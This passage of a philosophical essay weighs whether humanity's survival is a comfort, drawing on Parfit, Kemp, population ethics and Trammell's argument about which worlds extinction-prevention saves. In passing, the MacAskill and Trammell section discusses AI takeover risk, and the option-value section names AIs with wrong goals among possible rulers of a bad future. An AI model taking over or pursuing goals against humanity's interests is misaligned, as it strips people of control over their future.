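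A small advantage would be enough if it lasted. Suppose two lineages start out equal in size. One keeps its numbers steady, while the other has given up everything enjoyable and grows by 0.1% a year. After 10,000 years the joyless lineage would be about 22,000 times as numerous as the other. This is selection with offspring, and the joyless lineage would be very successful if judged by survival.

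Hanson's picture of an economy of copied human minds, which Mogensen discusses, is similar in some ways. Because copying would be cheap, employers could make a copy for a single task and end it after minutes or hours. Hanson expects these short-lived copies to do most of the work and competition to favour minds that accept being copied in this way.

Bostrom presents these outcomes as possibilities, not forecasts. The pleasures of life might take so little time and energy that they barely put anyone at a disadvantage, and sociable, rested workers might do better work. A joyful minority could also keep its share of the world if laws protected its property, though those laws would have to hold as its rivals increasingly outnumbered it. Bostrom's remedy is a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, which could ensure that the things we value remained an advantage. But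 a power strong enough to steer evolution could also become a permanent tyranny, which Bostrom counts as an existential risk.

### When states collapse

History has no example of human extinction, but hundreds of states have ended while their people lived on. If a state's survival were a good guide to its people's welfare, these people should have become worse off.

Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that people who survived the collapse of their society often became better off. Kemp's "Goliaths" are societies in which a few people dominate the rest by controlling food, weapons and information. Kilian (2025) reports in *The Cost of Greatness* that Kemp finds states last 326 years on average, and empires of more than a million square kilometres only 155. When a state ends, a new ruler usually takes over and life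 goes on. Kemp reserves the word "collapse" for the more drastic case in which a society loses its hierarchy, its dense population and much of its energy supply.

The main evidence of people's welfare is skeletons, because people who eat well and avoid disease as children tend to grow taller. Kemp writes in *The rewards of ruin* that kings in Greece were about 6 cm taller than peasants before the Bronze Age collapse around 1200 BC. After the collapse, men's heights rose across the eastern Mediterranean. People in Italy had been growing taller before Rome's rise, but the increase slowed under the empire, leaving Romans about 8 cm shorter than the earlier trend would have made them. After the western empire fell, heights rose across continental Europe, and skeletons show less tooth decay and fewer signs of infection and injury.

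Kemp's explanation is that most past states were predatory. They took grain as tax, and after a collapse farmers no longer had to grow it and could eat a more varied diet. People also left crowded cities, where diseases spread easily. Kemp finds a modern parallel in Somalia, whose government fell in 1991. Fighting increased, but infant mortality, extreme poverty and almost every other measure of the quality of life improved, and by more than in stable neighbouring countries.

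The fall of Rome is a more doubtful example than Kemp's account suggests. In ACOUP's *Rome* (2022), the historian Bret Devereaux accepts that people could plausibly have left the cities for a better life on the land, but thinks the evidence is against it. If they had, archaeologists should find more rural settlements. In most of the west they find far fewer, often by half or more. Sixth-century villages are harder to detect, because people built in wood and owned less pottery, but Devereaux thinks the decline is too large and consistent for this to explain all of it. By one estimate, Italy did not regain its Roman population until about 1250. Devereaux infers that farming and trade became less productive, people ate worse, and more mothers and infants died. Oxford University Press' *The Fall of Rome* likewise describes a startling fall in western living standards between the fifth and seventh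 centuries, which affected everybody from peasants to kings.

Devereaux first supported this with an earlier study that found thigh bones became much shorter in the fifth century, but a later note on the same page withdraws that part of the argument. Jongman, Jacobs and Klein Goldewijk (2019), in *Health and wealth in the Roman Empire*, used data on some 10,000 people and found instead that bodily health declined as the empire's population grew and improved as it shrank, although diet and most other measures of prosperity moved the other way. They mostly blame disease, which spreads more easily where people live close together and trade over long distances. Devereaux still suspects the data, because rich Romans often cremated their dead, which would leave too many poor people among the skeletons. Book and Sword's *The Key Question in the Fall of the Roman Empire* argues more firmly that something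 went terribly wrong with people's health under Rome, just as they acquired more goods than ever before.

Romans may have been richer and sicker than the people who came after them, so whether Rome's collapse was good for ordinary people depends partly on how one weighs pottery and trade against disease. It also depends on whether one counts the dead. The Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, and the survivors were better off because labour was scarce and they could stop farming the poorer land. Suppose that 900 people have a welfare of 4 each, a plague kills 300 of them, and the remaining 600 rise to 5. Average welfare has risen by a quarter, but total welfare has fallen from 3,600 to 3,000. Tall skeletons from after a collapse are not evidence about which of these matters.

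Kemp doesn't expect the next collapse to be like the earlier ones. Under his proposed "Somalia-Denmark rule", a collapse does more harm the more helpful the state is and the more its citizens rely on it. In his review *Goliath's Curse* (*Peace Magazine*, 2026), Stephen Riggins notes that critics have accused Kemp of exaggerating the benefits of collapse. Riggins adds that Kemp puts the chance of a worldwide collapse before 2100 at between 20% and 50%, and thinks it might be permanent. The past is therefore poor evidence that survivors of a global catastrophe would do well, but it does show that an institution's survival does not always benefit the people inside it.

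### Parfit's three outcomes

Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, gave the standard thought experiment on the value of survival itself at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compares three outcomes:

- peace;
- a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people;
- a nuclear war that kills everybody.

Peace is better than a war that kills 99% of people, and such a war is better than extinction. Parfit thought the second difference was much larger than the first, though he expected most people to think the first was larger.

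If only deaths count, Parfit is wrong, because with today's population the 99% war would kill about 8.2 billion people and extinction would kill only 83 million more. Parfit disagreed that only deaths count, mainly because extinction would also prevent all future lives. Bostrom conservatively estimates that there could be 10^16 of these, more than a million for every person alive today. Parfit also thought that the greatest achievements in art and science were still to come. *High risk, low reward* lists further losses that other philosophers have stressed, such as the end of all families and cultures, and projects that nobody would ever finish.

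These reasons support Parfit only if the survivors of the 99% war would probably recover. Let *F* be the value of a long and good future, and assume that peace would secure it. Let *R* be the chance that the survivors get back on course for it. If *F* is so large that the deaths themselves hardly affect the sum, then

$$\text{peace} - \text{99\% war} \approx (1-R)F, \qquad \text{99\% war} - \text{extinction} \approx RF$$

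Parfit's claim that the last 1% of deaths would be a greater loss than the first 99% holds only if *R*, the survivors' chance of recovering, is more than one half. Nobody has good evidence about *R*, and if it were 30%, the first 99% of deaths would destroy more of the expected value at stake than the last 1% would.

Parfit's view also depends on the future being long. *High risk, low reward* uses a simple model by Ord in which each century of human life is worth *v* and carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is 999 centuries' worth of value if *r* is 0.1%, but only four if *r* is 20%. Suppose that the survivors of the 99% war are certain to rebuild if nothing else kills them first, and that the three centuries this takes are worth nothing. With a risk of 0.1%, the war destroys about 3 centuries' worth of value and extinction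 would destroy another 996, so Parfit is clearly right. With a risk of 20%, the war destroys 1.95 and extinction another 2.05, so the two losses are almost equal. Someone who thinks that humanity will always be in great danger therefore has less reason to agree with Parfit, and less reason to find comfort in the survival of the species.

### How people judge the three outcomes

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about what most people think. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace sounds good for other reasons, and did not say what the catastrophe was. They also lowered the deaths in the middle outcome from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. They asked participants to rank the three outcomes, then asked those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last which gap was greater.

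In the plain version, only 23% of the British participants and 19% of the Americans thought that the gap between 80% dying and everybody dying was greater. Parfit had guessed correctly that most people would disagree with him, and they did so even though the altered numbers made it easier to agree. Counting only deaths, the gap that Parfit thought smaller is four times the other one here, compared with 99 times in his own example.

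Schubert and colleagues randomly gave other participants one of four altered versions. The table shows how many of those who gave the expected ranking judged that the final step to extinction was the greater one.

| Version | British public | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of people | 23% | 19% |
| Same, but the victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Catastrophe makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
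| People die, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants eventually live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

The zebra and sterilisation versions tested whether people focus on the victims. Zebras' deaths presumably move us less than human deaths, and sterilisation kills nobody. More people agreed with Parfit in both versions, although the American result for sterilisation was not quite statistically significant. The reminder also raised agreement, which suggests that many people had not thought about the distant future, but it may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted.

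In the utopia version, humanity recovers after the 80% catastrophe and then lives for a very long time, far more happily than today. This set *R* to 1 and made *F* enormous in the sum above, and about seven in ten people agreed with Parfit. So part of the disagreement is probably about whether humanity would recover and how good its future would be. About a quarter of the British and a third of the Americans still disagreed, and they may not think that preventing a happy life is like ending one.

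Oxford students gave similar answers, with 37% agreeing with Parfit in the plain version and 77% in the utopia version. Of 28 people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, 24 agreed with Parfit even in the plain version. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to agree, which Schubert and colleagues take as a hint that more people would agree if they thought more about the question. But this correlation doesn't show that Parfit's answer is correct.

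An earlier survey in the same paper found that 78% of Americans think human extinction would be bad. The better they expected the future to be, the worse they judged extinction. Newer surveys in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that 66% to 70% of participants in the United States and China thought extinction within the next century would be bad. Most of the rest thought it would be neither good nor bad, and 7% to 9% thought it would be good. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly for thinking it bad were the loss of all human progress, our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. Only the last is mainly about the welfare of people alive now.

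### What different views of value imply

Philosophers who study population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people in them, disagree about how much the future lives in Parfit's example matter. Suppose that 100 people have lived so far, each with a welfare of 5, on a scale where a life at 0 is neither good nor bad for the person living it. History could now end, continue with 10 people at 9, or continue with 1,000 people at 1. Three well-known views score the results as follows, where *w* is each person's welfare, *n* is the number of people who ever live, and *c* is a fixed "critical level", here set at 2:

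$$\text{total} = \sum_i w_i \qquad \text{critical-level} = \sum_i (w_i - c) \qquad \text{average} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i$$

| What happens next | Total | Critical-level | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else is born | 500 | 300 | 5 |
| 10 people at 9 | 590 | 370 | 5.4 |
| 1,000 people at 1 | 1,500 | −700 | 1.4 |

On all three views, the small, contented population is better than extinction. The large, poor population is the best of the three outcomes on the total view and the worst on the other two.

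#### The total view

The total view holds that every additional life worth living makes the world better, so it offers the most comfort to those who expect humanity to recover. If the survivors of a terrible war had vast numbers of descendants with good lives, the value of those lives could far outweigh the harm of all the deaths. The comfort disappears if most of the later lives would be miserable.

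The main objection to the total view is what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. The view implies that for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit imagined such lives as having no suffering but nothing in them except "muzak and potatoes". Mogensen points out that the survival of our species may involve a choice of this kind, because people displace wild animals. A world without humans might contain many more creatures, each with a life only just worth living, and on the total view that could be the better world. Whether it would be better depends on how well wild animals live, which is very uncertain.

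One way to avoid the repugnant conclusion is to treat some goods as higher than others. Welfare then has two parts, and a life that contains any amount of the higher goods, such as friendship or understanding, outranks any number of lives that contain only simple pleasures. This view also implies that enough good in one human life could outweigh the mild misery of any number of chickens, which some people will find troubling.

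#### The critical-level view

On the critical-level view, an additional life improves the world only if its welfare is above a critical level *c*. Survival is therefore comforting only if later generations live well. A few centuries of hunger after a war would count against survival, even if nobody alive then regretted being born.

The critical-level view implies that creating someone who is glad to be alive could make the world worse, which many people find hard to accept. It also implies that the world might be better without most animals, since few are likely to reach a level high enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion. Mogensen considers setting a lower level for animals that have little sense of their own past and future, but then enough ants with lives barely worth living would be better than a flourishing humanity. If each copy's life were slightly good, Hanson's economy of short-lived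 copies could be wonderful on the total view and a moral catastrophe on the critical-level view.

#### The average view

On the average view, later generations improve the world only if they live better than the average of everybody before them. Centuries of peace and moderate comfort after a catastrophe could therefore make the world worse if earlier people had been happier, and a small surviving community could make it better if its members did very well.

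The average view implies that adding miserable lives can make the world better. Parfit showed this with a case in which sadistic tyrants make most people suffer so much that their lives are worse than nothing. The tyrants promise that if these people have children, the children will suffer slightly less, so having the children would raise the average. Most philosophers in the field find this implication extremely implausible. But when Mogensen and others put concrete examples to people outside philosophy, those people tended to approve of adding miserable lives that raised the average.

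The view also makes the value of our survival depend on creatures we have no contact with. If the average covers all sentient beings, it includes the wild animals of the past, whose lives might have been bad overall. In that case even fairly bad human lives could raise the average. Life on other planets would count too, so we would need some idea of how aliens fare to work out whether human extinction would be bad.

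#### Person-affecting views

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, so never being born is no loss. In Parfit's example, extinction is then worse than a war that kills 99% of people mainly because it kills another 83 million. The generations that would have followed don't count as victims. Anyone who holds this view can take comfort in the survival of those 83 million for their own sake, but not in the lives of the survivors' descendants. People alive now may still care about what comes after them, and they lose something if their children, their language or their life's work has no future.

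Most people who lean this way make an exception for terrible lives. They think it is bad to create someone whose life will be miserable, but not good to create someone whose life will be happy. This seems to imply that humanity should die out, since any long future will include some miserable people and the happy ones can't make up for them. Mogensen argues that it doesn't, because the inference assumes that a bad thing and a neutral thing always add up to a bad thing.

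To see why that assumption fails on this view, suppose Ann lives alone with a welfare of 5. Adding Ben, with a welfare of 1, makes things neither better nor worse. But a world in which both have 4 is surely better than one in which Ann has 5 and Ben has 1, because welfare is equal and the total is higher. So it can't be worse than Ann living alone at 5, which means Ben's existence has somehow cancelled Ann's loss of welfare.

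The same reasoning can cancel gains. A world with Ann and Ben both at 5 is no better than one with Ann alone at 5, but it is better than a world with Ann at 6 and Ben at 1. So that last world is no better than Ann alone at 5, although Ann has gained. This is the main difficulty for the view. If adding happy people can cancel both losses and gains, we may be unable to say that a very long future is better or worse than extinction, whatever else is good or bad about it.

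#### Valuing humanity for its own sake

The philosopher Johann Frick accepts that creating happy people doesn't in itself make the world better, but he gives a different reason to prevent extinction. According to Mogensen, Frick argued in 2017 that humanity is valuable in itself because of its unique capacities for thought, feeling and moral concern, and that the right response to something valuable is to want it to last. We want a great painting to survive, but not because we want as many paintings as possible. This would explain why many people hope humanity will continue for a very long time without wanting the largest possible population.

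Frick's view gives the clearest reason to take comfort in the survival of the species. A war that killed 99% of people would leave enough survivors to carry on the things that make humanity valuable, whereas extinction would end them. The difference between these two outcomes could therefore be greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, as Parfit thought, even if *R* were fairly low. But the survivors would have to keep the capacities that Frick values. Wells's Eloi have lost much of what he values, and Bostrom's unconscious machines would have none of it. The survival of the species would also be no consolation for the survivors' suffering, because it is valuable for a different reason.

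Combining Frick's argument with the view that adding happy lives is neutral invites an objection. If such lives can cancel gains, they may also cancel the value of humanity's survival, in which case extinction would not be worse overall. Mogensen also doubts that humanity deserves this kind of concern. Frick's view resembles G. A. Cohen's account of conserving valuable things, but Cohen applied his account only to things that are valuable on the whole, and excluded unjust institutions even if they had some good features. We have also driven many other species to extinction. Over the past 500 years, mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have been disappearing at least as fast as in the great mass extinctions, and anyone who values species for their own sake has to count that against us.

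The philosopher Robert Nozick wrote in 1989 that after the Holocaust, the end of humankind would no longer be "a special tragedy", because the species that did this had lost its claim to be worth preserving. Many people will reject this, since the victims and the rescuers were human too. But a war that killed 99% of us would be a far larger crime by the same species, so anyone persuaded by Nozick could take little comfort in the survival of the rest.

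## The argument that extinction risk removes the worst futures

The fourth comfort is that human extinction would also prevent humanity's worst futures. A world tyranny that lasted for millions of years might be worse than no civilisation at all, and so might an endless series of world wars. If such futures are likely, extinction would be a smaller loss than it seems. It would be smaller still if catastrophes mostly struck civilisations that were heading for such a future anyway. The same kind of selection removed the reckless in the example of 1,000 civilisations, but here it applies to our own possible futures.

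### War as a fuse

People who want to reduce existential risk often point to the enormous size of the future. By one of Bostrom's calculations, cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times a million lives. Philip Trammell found a gap in this reasoning in *Which World Gets Saved* (2018). Preventing a catastrophe makes a difference only if it would otherwise have happened, and the worlds where that is true may not be average ones. A "world" here is a way things might be, for all we know.

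Trammell's example is human violence. Violence may go on declining, as the psychologist Steven Pinker has argued it did in the past, until people live in peace for good. Or some anger and impulsiveness may always remain, and break out from time to time in torture and world wars. Suppose the first future would be very good and the second very bad. A war that ended humanity would be more likely in the second, so the danger of such a war would be "a source of consolation, not worry". Trammell compares this danger to a fuse, which turns off the lights before the family burns.

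On these assumptions, deflecting an asteroid is worthwhile, because asteroids hit peaceful worlds as often as violent ones. But someone might oppose the work of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which tries to reduce nuclear dangers, because preventing nuclear war would mostly save violent worlds.

Trammell doesn't claim that this is true of nuclear war. In the discussion under the post, he says he used the example only to illustrate that the value of the future may depend on which catastrophe we have averted. Both kinds of future might be good, for instance, but preventing war might do less good than deflecting an asteroid. Bunkers stocked with food are an extreme case, since they would prevent extinction only after a war had destroyed most of the world, and the future after that would probably be worse than average. Trammell reports that Ord and another philosopher, William MacAskill, thought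 the general point was a good one and had not considered it before.

A successful defence can also be evidence of more danger to come. One reader of the post gave the example of a bioterrorist attack that would have killed everybody. If defences stopped it, somebody must have been willing and able to make it. It might then be better to spend money on stopping such people, whatever weapon they choose, as well as on defences against today's biological methods.

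### The average value of a saved future

Trammell makes the argument in words, but a formula makes it easier to test. Divide the possible worlds into types, and for each type let

- *p* be our credence in it, meaning how likely we think it is that we live in a world of that type;
- Δ be the amount by which prevention cuts the chance of catastrophe there;
- *v* be the value of its future, on a scale where extinction is 0.

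Then *p* × Δ is the chance that we live in a world of that type and that prevention saves it. The average value of the futures that prevention saves, weighted by this chance, is

$$V^* = \frac{\sum p\,\Delta\,v}{\sum p\,\Delta}$$

This is the conditional value of the future. If it is negative, preventing the catastrophe makes the expected future worse.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that we live in a peaceful type of world, whose future is worth 100 and which has a 1% risk of destroying itself in a war. There is a 30% chance that we live in a violent type, whose future is worth −50 and which has a 20% risk. Without any prevention, 99% of the peaceful worlds and 80% of the violent ones survive, and the average value of the surviving futures is

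$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.99 \times 100 - 0.3 \times 0.8 \times 50}{0.7 \times 0.99 + 0.3 \times 0.8} \approx +61$$

If prevention removes the whole risk in both types, the futures that it saves have an average value of

$$V^* = \frac{0.7 \times 0.01 \times 100 - 0.3 \times 0.2 \times 50}{0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.2} \approx -34$$

Violent worlds are 30% of the total but about 90% of those that prevention saves. Halving the risk in both types of world would give the same average, because the average depends only on the relative size of the cuts.

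The risk of war improves the future as a whole much less than the gap between +61 and −34 suggests. Counting extinction as 0, the expected value of the future is 57.3 with the risk of war and 55 without it. The difference is only 2.3 points because four out of five violent worlds survive, even on assumptions that favour the argument that extinction removes them.

### Well-run and badly-run worlds

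The argument can matter even if no future is worse than extinction. In *The basic case for better futures*, MacAskill and Trammell (2025) imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it survives, the expected value of a well-run world is 19% of that of the best feasible future, and that of a badly run one is only 1%, so the average is 10%. The risk of existential catastrophe is 2% in the well-run world and 38% in the badly run one. If we learn that our efforts prevented a catastrophe, we should be 95% sure that we live in the badly run world. The expected value of the future we saved is then only 1.9% of the best feasible value, so saving it was worth about a fifth of what we might have thought.

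MacAskill and Trammell think that a world with high existential risk is probably "a shambles in other ways, too". They add that such worlds may be more prone to threats and to suffering on an enormous scale, so on some moral views the average value of a saved future could be negative.

MacAskill and Trammell also describe a case that points the other way. Nobody knows how much ability an AI could in principle get out of a given amount of computing. If it is a great deal, AI could become dangerous sooner, and the risk of takeover would be higher. But a civilisation that survived could also do far more good with the same computers, so preventing an AI takeover would mostly save worlds with unusually valuable futures. They think their first argument is stronger but accept that this is debatable.

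### The worst futures may also be the safest

MacAskill and Trammell note that if we prevent a catastrophe, we probably live in a world where the yearly risk is high, so another catastrophe may follow. This makes saving a good world less valuable, but it also limits the harm a violent one can do.

In Ord's simple model of a constant risk per century, a civilisation with a 20% risk can expect four more centuries, and one with a 1% risk can expect 99. If a violent century is as bad as a peaceful century is good, then under the same credences and risks as before, the futures that prevention saves are worth about seven peaceful centuries on average. For the average to be negative, a violent century would have to be almost three times as bad as a peaceful century is good.

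A very bad future has to last a long time, and it can last only if something protects it from catastrophe. A tyranny could protect itself by watching everybody closely enough to prevent wars and engineered plagues. Suppose we change the example so that 60% of worlds are peaceful, 30% are violent as before, and 10% end up under such a tyranny, with a future worth −200 and a risk of only 0.1%. Without catastrophes, the violent worlds would contribute −15 to the expected value of the future and the tyrannies −20. Catastrophe removes 3 points of harm from the violent worlds and 0.02 from the tyrannies, so extinction risk prevents less than a tenth of the total harm.

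### Accidents

Many catastrophes might happen by accident, and an accident is weak evidence that a civilisation is violent. When a commenter raised this objection, Trammell replied that preventing nuclear war would still disproportionately save violent worlds, as long as some of the effort went into stopping deliberate attacks. But he conceded that the Nuclear Threat Initiative may not differ much from asteroid deflection in this respect, since much of the Initiative's work should also prevent accidents.

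Suppose that accidents cause a 5% risk in both types of world and deliberate attacks add another 5% in the violent type. The futures that prevention saves then average

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.05 \times 100 - 0.3 \times 0.10 \times 50}{0.7 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.10} \approx +31$$

Violent worlds now make up 46% of the worlds that prevention saves. With these values for the two futures, the average is positive as long as accidents cause about half or more of the total risk.

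The share of nuclear risk that comes from accidents is hard to estimate. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert put the chance at 5% and the median superforecaster at 1%. Williams and colleagues also asked how much this risk would fall if every nuclear-armed state reviewed how it might come to use its weapons accidentally or inadvertently, and planned how to reduce the danger. The median expert said by 20% and the median superforecaster by 10%. If the reviews could prevent only unintended use, these estimates imply that unintended use accounts for at least 10–20% of the risk. The true share is probably larger, because no review would catch everything, but nobody has shown that it is as large as half.

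If accidents are equally common in peaceful and violent worlds, a policy that prevents only accidents would save both types in equal proportion, so Trammell's argument should not apply to it. In the example, the futures it saved would average 55, the same as for asteroid deflection. But accidents may be more common in one type than the other.

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett) distinguishes 14 ways in which a nuclear war could start. These differ partly in whether a war or crisis comes first, whether there is a false alarm, and whether leaders escalate on purpose. A violent world would have more wars and crises, and a frightened officer in a crisis is more likely to believe a false alarm. Suppose that accidents cause a 2% risk in peaceful worlds and an 8% risk in violent ones, and that deliberate attacks still add 5% in violent ones. The futures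 that prevention saves would then average about −10.

### Wars that leave survivors

Trammell's example also assumes that war brings the value of the future to roughly zero, either because everybody dies or because the survivors remain stuck in a new Stone Age. If some people survived, as is likely, and rebuilt the same kind of society, the war would only have delayed the violent future.

The survivors' future might also be worse than the one they lost. In a thesis, Rozendal (2019) argues that we should expect a global catastrophe short of extinction to make the long-term future worse. If most catastrophes would leave survivors, this is a reason to prevent them even for someone unsure whether extinction would be bad.

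If wars that don't kill everybody make the future even slightly worse, that harm would outweigh the benefit of extinction removing bad futures. Suppose one war in a hundred kills everybody. In the original example, preventing a hundred wars would then save one future with an expected value of −34. If each of the other 99 wars would have made the future worse by half a point, preventing them would gain about 50 points, so prevention would be good overall.

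One reader of Trammell's post recalled a similar idea in Seth Baum's work, that some collapses might be for the best. If recovery is fairly quick, it may be better for a violent civilisation to destroy itself before it has the technology to kill everybody. But that is comforting only if the people who rebuild are less violent than those who came before.

### Whether a violent civilisation can change

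One commenter objected that Trammell's argument assumes a fixed human nature, when a violent world might later become peaceful. Somebody about to start a nuclear war might be reacting to unusual circumstances, or might be more violent than most people. Even if the war were evidence about people in general, it would be evidence only about people now. Culture changes behaviour a great deal even when nobody plans it, and the science of changing behaviour on purpose is young. The commenter thought we might learn to reduce violence within decades, and do far more within centuries.

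The same commenter had heard humanity compared to a child we might trust with scissors but not an assault rifle. Relying too heavily on Trammell's argument would be like letting the child keep the rifle, on the grounds that any disaster would only prove the child was always going to be reckless.

In the original example, a modest chance of reform would justify preventing war. If just over a quarter of the violent civilisations that survived later became peaceful, the futures that prevention saved would no longer be negative on average. If half did, the average would be about +33.

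Trammell agreed that this was a good reason not to rely much on the nuclear example. He added that the value of a saved future could depend on other things, such as how technology develops. The commenter replied that physics limits what technology can do, but whether people use it well depends on their psychology, which can change. That reply is convincing if people have centuries to change. If one group could soon make its rule permanent, the character of the people in charge at that moment would matter much more than what their descendants might have become.

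Another reader pointed out that Pinker does not think people have a peaceful nature. Pinker credits the decline in violence to trade, better social norms and women's growing power, which hold violent instincts in check. Trammell answered that his two possibilities were about how low violence can eventually go. In one, people can become perfectly peaceful, and in the other, they can never do better than, say, one world war per century.

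Efforts to make people more peaceful, a form of trajectory change, largely avoid the problem. They prevent a war only by making people more peaceful, so they mostly save worlds with good prospects. Trammell makes this point about attempts to widen the range of beings whose welfare people care about.

### People alive now

Preventing a war also saves the people alive at the time, whichever type of world they live in. *V** excludes this benefit because it measures only the value of the future. Even if the futures that prevention saves were bad on average, this benefit could be a sufficient reason to prevent the war.

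How much it matters that preventing a nuclear war would save everyone alive today depends on population ethics. If each of the future lives that Bostrom thinks possible matters as much as one of ours, saving the present population adds little to the total. On a person-affecting view, it is most of the reason to prevent the war. Many people also believe that we have duties to those who already exist, and that no guess about the distant future could excuse us from them. They should therefore reject leaving a nuclear danger in place in the hope that it will prevent a worse future.

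### Our own choice as evidence

Trammell also asks whether choosing to prevent a catastrophe should make us more hopeful about the future. A commenter suggested that it should, because if we restrain malicious people now, others will probably do the same later.

Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of evidence should affect the decision. Evidential decision theorists think you should choose the act that would be the best news about the world if you learned you had chosen it, while causal decision theorists think you should consider only what the act would bring about.

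Suppose that 60% of peaceful civilisations and 50% of violent ones try to prevent war, and that those that try always succeed. If we try, we are 74% likely to be a peaceful civilisation, and the expected value of the future is about 61. If we don't, the figures are 65% and about 51. Evidential decision theory therefore favours trying. Causal decision theory opposes it, because trying would only remove the risk of war without making us peaceful, and in the original example removing that risk lowers the expected value from 57.3 to 55.

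Trammell declined to take a side in the discussion. Critics of evidential decision theory would say it is a mistake to do something harmful merely because doing it would be a good sign. The disagreement matters here only if preventing war would make the expected future worse.

### How much depends on guesses

Nobody knows the value of a violent future, which largely determines whether preventing war looks good or bad. The table uses several guesses for that value and shows the average value of the futures that prevention saves under each. The value of a peaceful future is fixed at 100, and our credence in the peaceful type at 70%.

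| Value of a violent future | War risk of 1% if peaceful, 20% if violent | War risk of 5% if peaceful, 10% if violent | Asteroid risk, equal in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| −200 | −169 | −38 | +10 |
| −50 | −34 | +31 | +55 |
| 0 | +10 | +54 | +70 |
| +20 | +28 | +63 | +76 |

If a violent future is worth +20, preventing war is good in every case. With the 1% and 20% risks, however, the futures it saves are worth much less on average than those that survive unaided, which average 79. The average value of the saved futures becomes negative in that version only if a violent future is worth less than about −12.

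There are reasons to think even a violent future would be better than nothing. One of the first people to reply to Trammell argued that people seek out what makes them happy more often than not, that pain is probably no easier to create than pleasure, and that enjoyment and rewards should outweigh punishment and torture. If so, reducing existential risk is still a good rule of thumb. Trammell thought a careful analysis might well support this conclusion, but wanted somebody to do it first. Another commenter suggested that some people could work on the philosophy while most worked on preventing catastrophes that would end that work, and Trammell agreed.

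Opinions are still unsettled. In 2025, a participant in the Effective Altruism Forum's *Discussion Thread* on weighing survival against the quality of the future wrote that the value of a surviving civilisation's future "seems positive to me, but not robustly so".

Lukas Gloor, who has written about how to prevent large-scale suffering, commented on Trammell's post in 2022 that he often uses this kind of reasoning but isn't sure it ever leads him to a useful conclusion. He thinks it matters most when we are very uncertain, but may help least then, because great uncertainty makes it hard to achieve much. This is a fair criticism of using the formula to choose between policies. It counts equally against the fourth comfort, which depends on being confident that the worlds that would destroy themselves are also the ones with terrible futures.

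### Surviving now and deciding later

Another argument for preventing extinction, the option value argument, seems to avoid these guesses. If humanity dies out, nobody can bring it back, but if it survives, people can learn more and decide later whether to continue. The same reasoning applies to smaller decisions, such as whether to settle space.

Suppose there is an even chance that settling space would be worth 100 or −100. Committing to settle now has an expected value of 0. If our descendants first find out which it is and settle only if the result would be good, the expected value is 50.

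This calculation assumes that our descendants will care about the answer and be free to act on it. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a 2023 forum post, argues that this assumption fails in the worst futures. People who live under a tyranny or through endless wars are unlikely to reflect carefully and then agree to let humanity die out, even if that would be best, since a world where people could do that would probably not be so terrible.

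The post quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who similarly argue that only relatively good futures contain option value. Future decision-makers would give up settling space for moral reasons only if they had good values and little selfishness, and such people would probably settle it fairly decently anyway. The greatest harm would come from indifferent or malicious rulers, including AIs with the wrong goals, who would make worse decisions than we would now. The post also quotes Anthony DiGiovanni, who adds that if people settled distant stars before they had worked out what was right, the distances could make it very hard to coordinate afterwards.

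In the example of settling space, suppose there is only a one in five chance that the people in charge would decide well, and that otherwise they would settle space regardless. The option is then worth 10, not 50.

The option to stop adds little to the case for saving Trammell's violent worlds either. For it to raise the average value of the saved futures to zero in the original example, about 77% of the surviving violent civilisations would have to choose to end themselves. That seems far less likely than a quarter of them becoming peaceful, so the hope of reform is a much better reason to save a violent world than the hope that it will choose to stop.

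Careful reflection may not be enough either. A commenter on the 2023 post pointed out that many people value retribution or would severely punish outsiders and dissenters, so humans might think for a long time and still choose something terrible. The commenter compared this to machines that want to fill the universe with paperclips and pause to consider whether to make them green or blue. Another commenter noted that survivors could also lose control and cause a worst-case future.

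The post itself does not recommend raising the risk of extinction. It recommends devoting some effort to making the future better if humanity survives.

Gloor, whom the post also quotes, thinks option value still has some weight. Even a civilisation that reflected wisely could have some suffering left to prevent, and our descendants might discover new considerations. If many of them also came to believe, after long reflection, that a large future full of happy people is very valuable, the future would probably be better by that standard than it looks to us now. He doesn't think this makes preventing extinction a top priority for someone who thinks it only slightly likely that creating good futures matters more than preventing bad ones, but he considers it highly relevant for someone who thinks it reasonably likely.

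## Whether other civilisations could make up for the loss of ours

The fifth comfort is that another civilisation will survive even if ours doesn't. It assumes only that this civilisation would use the space and time we left behind about as well as we would have. Unlike the fourth comfort, it doesn't require our own future to be bad. The other civilisation might descend from another animal on Earth or come from a distant planet.

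### Another species on Earth

Earth should stay habitable for complex life for about another 1.1 billion years, according to the figure used in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021). That is less than the 1.5 billion in Hanson's earlier post, but still about three times as long as vertebrates have lived on land.

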